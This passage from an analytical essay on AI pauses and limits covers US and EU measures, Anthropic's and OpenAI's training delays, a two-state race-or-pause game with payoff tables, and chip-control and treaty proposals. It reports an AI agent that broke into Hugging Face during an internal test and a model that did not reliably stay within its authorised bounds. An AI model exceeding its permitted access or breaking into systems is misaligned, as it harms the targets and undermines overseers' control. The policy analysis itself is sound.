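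The bill also has a large gap because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

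| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Request that OpenAI stagger GPT-5.6 (June) | A request, without a law behind it | Limit |
| EU enforcement powers (August) | In force | Limit |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary, with dates for some steps | Limit |
| Support for more data centres (September) | Administration policy | Promotion |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | At work on its 120-day task | Promotion and limit |
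| California's emergency shutdown orders (November) | Proposal | Limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | In committee | Limit |
| Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Under negotiation in the defence bill | Limit on a rival, which protects the American lead |
| Bans on superintelligence | Ideas for the next Congress | Abandonment of more capable models, if permanent |

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly everything. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions bipartisan interest in banning it but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in November's elections, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. That majority is short of the 60 votes a ban would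 normally need there, and Trump could veto one.

### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that the industry had to slow down. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, that it would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that it would last longer if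 progress was poor.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. For the first 14 days, Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to develop its successors, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone.

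Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Some people in the industry distrust these appeals. Freedom Bunker's mocking article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the power to stop AI. Le Pogam has his own business interest, but the Air Force researchers of 1986 saw that an organisation may propose cuts to control what happens next, and AI companies could have the same motive.

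Anthropic's share price is inconclusive evidence of how much investors expected the delay to cost. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which suggests that investors did not expect a large cost. But the shares had fallen the week before, and Reuters reported on the day of the rise that Anthropic was about to announce something about encryption, so the rise may have had other causes.

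If the delays helped the companies' reputations or slowed their rivals, they are weak evidence on whether danger can outweigh profit. Any sacrifice was limited, because both companies kept selling their existing models. Neither company gave up building more capable ones.

### A hazard that falls on the state that decides

A government can often shift much of the risk of a dangerous technology onto other people, as the Soviet Union did when it moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan. But an AI system that nobody controlled might harm everyone, including the government that paid for it or allowed it. The weight w in the decision rule would then be close to 1 for much of the harm, and even a selfish state would have a reason to stop.

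Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn this idea into a game between two states. Each can race to build artificial superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. The result depends on five quantities:

- the capability gap (Δ), which is the leader's head start and is 0 when the states are level
- technological uncertainty (σ), or doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes even a state with a lead less sure of winning
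- the winner's advantage (A), between 0 and 1, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − A
- the safety level (s), which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control
- the cost of losing control (K), which both states suffer and which is measured against the value of a safe win

Roussel and colleagues call the third quantity W and the last C, but those letters would be easy to confuse with the ones in the decision rule.

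If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to its lead. If the two rivals are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, the racing state wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent. A is set to 1, so the loser gets nothing. Each state can race or pause, which gives four possible combinations.

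| State's choice | Rival's choice | State's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | State's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| Race | Pause | 82% | 12.3% | 0.695 − 0.123K |
| Pause | Race | 18% | 12.3% | 0.182 − 0.123K |
| Race | Race | 50% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.150K |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when K is above about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when K is above about 8.9. Between those values, a state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do.

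If K is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5, and one that broke the pause would expect only 0.08, so neither has a reason to cheat. If both are already racing, each expects −0.33, but a state that stopped alone would expect −0.43. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to stop first.

Stopping alone is unattractive partly because it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to about 12. The rival that keeps racing will probably win and may lose control of what it builds. Nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem. All nine nuclear-armed states have kept weapons that endanger their own people, so danger to itself is not enough to make a state stop. However, nuclear weapons are useful to their owners because they frighten enemies, while an AI system that nobody controls is useful to no one.

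The model greatly simplifies the problem by assuming only two states, which choose once, agree about the danger and each act as a single decision-maker. In the model, states also give up little by pausing, because delay carries no penalty and two equal states that both pause each still have an even chance of building a safe superintelligence. An agreement to abandon the technology would be harder to sustain. If both states agreed to give it up permanently and each valued the resulting stalemate at 0.5, a state that broke the agreement would be certain to win and would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15K. The agreement would hold only if K was above 2.3, compared with 1.6 for a pause.

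The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their views may have influenced the assumed 15 per cent risk, though they do not affect the arithmetic.

### A pause that keeps existing models running

In an article for Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe how governments could use the supply of chips to stop the training of new models without switching off existing ones. They belong to a group of researchers who call their plan a "hardwired pause".

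Companies use AI chips to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models but would keep making inference chips, including some with one approved model built into the circuits. As inference chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Scientists might still use training chips for declared projects at internationally governed sites.

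The plan depends on how few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. The Berkeley professors accept that inspectors might never find someone training a small model on one computer. But they argue that going far beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to disguise this as ordinary inference. They think such a pause could last a decade or more.

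They also name several weaknesses. Governments would first have to count the existing training chips. Cheating would become easier as programmers learned to train models with less computing. The companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless regulators controlled them.

That last problem might make a pause last longer. Model-specific chips are not very attractive now because better models replace old ones so quickly. Companies that spent heavily on these chips during a pause would lose money if it ended, so they might lobby to keep it. But Nvidia and other chipmakers would have to give up products in high demand, and would probably resist a pause from the beginning.

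In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose something stricter. The institute believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would apply to runs smaller than some that companies have already completed.

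Their draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let people build more capable models without exceeding the computing limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, that it would hurt financial markets, and that the political will does not exist yet.

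Both plans allow training to resume, so they are limits rather than abandonment, although Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how such an agreement could end. He surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most cover only what happens when one member wants to leave.

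Finke recommends that AI restrictions run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building. A short notice period would make the agreement easier to sign, but members could rely less on each other's promises.

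### Caution without a ban

AI Impacts' cases, such as American nuclear power, suggest that regulators and social norms can hold back valuable technologies for decades even if no government decides to give them up. Waiting periods, audits, approval of individual customers and local opposition to data centres could hold back AI in a similar way. The danger would then raise companies' costs, as it raised the cost of breeder reactors.

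Public opinion may be moving in that direction. In a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. According to Crowell & Moring, more than half of voters in November's elections said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. But data centres also raise people's electricity bills and use a lot of water, so these votes are poor evidence of how many people fear losing control of AI.

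AI does not yet have regulators like those in AI Impacts' examples. Companies mostly choose and pay their own auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's panel therefore suggested that state officials might assign the auditors.

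Speed is another difference. Builders needed years to finish each reactor, which gave regulators time to change the rules during construction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier. Rules that took an agency three years to write might cover models nobody used any more.

### Rivalry, probability and inspection

The usual objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in around six months.

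The game between two states partly supports this reply. If the leader's head start, Δ, is 0.2 and the other figures stay as they were, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice. It would then pause even against a racing rival if K was above about 1.4. The follower would not join the pause unless K was above about 3.6, because a cautious leader gives it a chance to overtake. Washington might therefore be worried enough to stop while Beijing, with the same view of the danger, preferred to continue.

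Rivalry with China would rule out a pause in AI development only if no agreement were possible, and nobody has seriously tested that. The three chip export bills before Congress, which Anthropic and OpenAI both support, might make an agreement harder to reach. One would forbid sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that a worldwide pause that relied on controlling chips was another way to keep China behind.

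People also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. Officials could at least count past accidents for reactors, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence because nobody has built one.

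The results depend heavily on the chance of losing control. If that chance was only 1.5 per cent for a winner that raced, and racing brought the same gain in speed, two equal states would keep to a joint pause only if K was above about 25. Neither would stop alone unless K was above about 113. A government that regarded losing control as the end of its country might set K that high, but one that imagined an expensive and recoverable disaster would not.

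Verification could also fail. The Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention in secret partly because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect its factories. Large data centres are easier to find than fermenters because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Finished models are much harder to control. California's advisers conceded that officials would struggle to disable a model already running on outside servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A pause on training avoids some of this difficulty because it mainly targets models that do not exist yet.

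Even within one country, lawmakers have not settled who should use a shutdown power. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. These problems are serious for an emergency power but matter less for a limit on training, which officials could set in advance as a number.

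### Officials who think the danger exaggerated

The decision rule uses the hazard as the government perceives it, and in 2026 the American president saw little hazard in AI. According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not share the fear that people might lose control of AI and says nobody can put a brake on its development. After the meeting of 3 December, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about encryption did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

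Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the declaration on its risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's order that year, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. But official concern can also fall. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The administration has still acted on particular dangers. It asked OpenAI to stagger a release because of what people might do with the model, and it wants companies to report break-ins by their own systems. Officials who doubt that AI could escape human control may still believe that it can break into a bank's computers. They can deal with that second danger through controls and slower releases, so it gives them a reason to limit AI but only a weak reason to ban it.

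### The premise each side has to defend

The sceptics are mostly right about the past, but to support their conclusion about AI they also have to show that a government would expect to gain more from the next generation of models than it would lose from the harm it fears. Revenue from today's models is not enough to show this.

People who expect danger to stop AI have to argue that enough officials in Washington and Beijing will take the risk of catastrophe seriously before one happens, and at about the same time. Germany's government changed its mind about reactors only after an accident in another country. An AI accident short of catastrophe might have the same effect, but by December the break-in at Hugging Face in July had led mainly to pauses, promises and bills to limit AI.

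They also have to show that each government could check whether the other had stopped. The Berkeley professors make the more plausible case, because their proposal would control chips that only a few companies can make and asks governments to give up less. Scher and colleagues' proposal would need inspectors to monitor much smaller groups of chips, as well as research.

Supporters of limits have much less to prove, because they only have to show that a particular rule would prevent more harm than it causes. They can accept that AI is valuable and that states will keep it, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons after they stopped testing them in the atmosphere.
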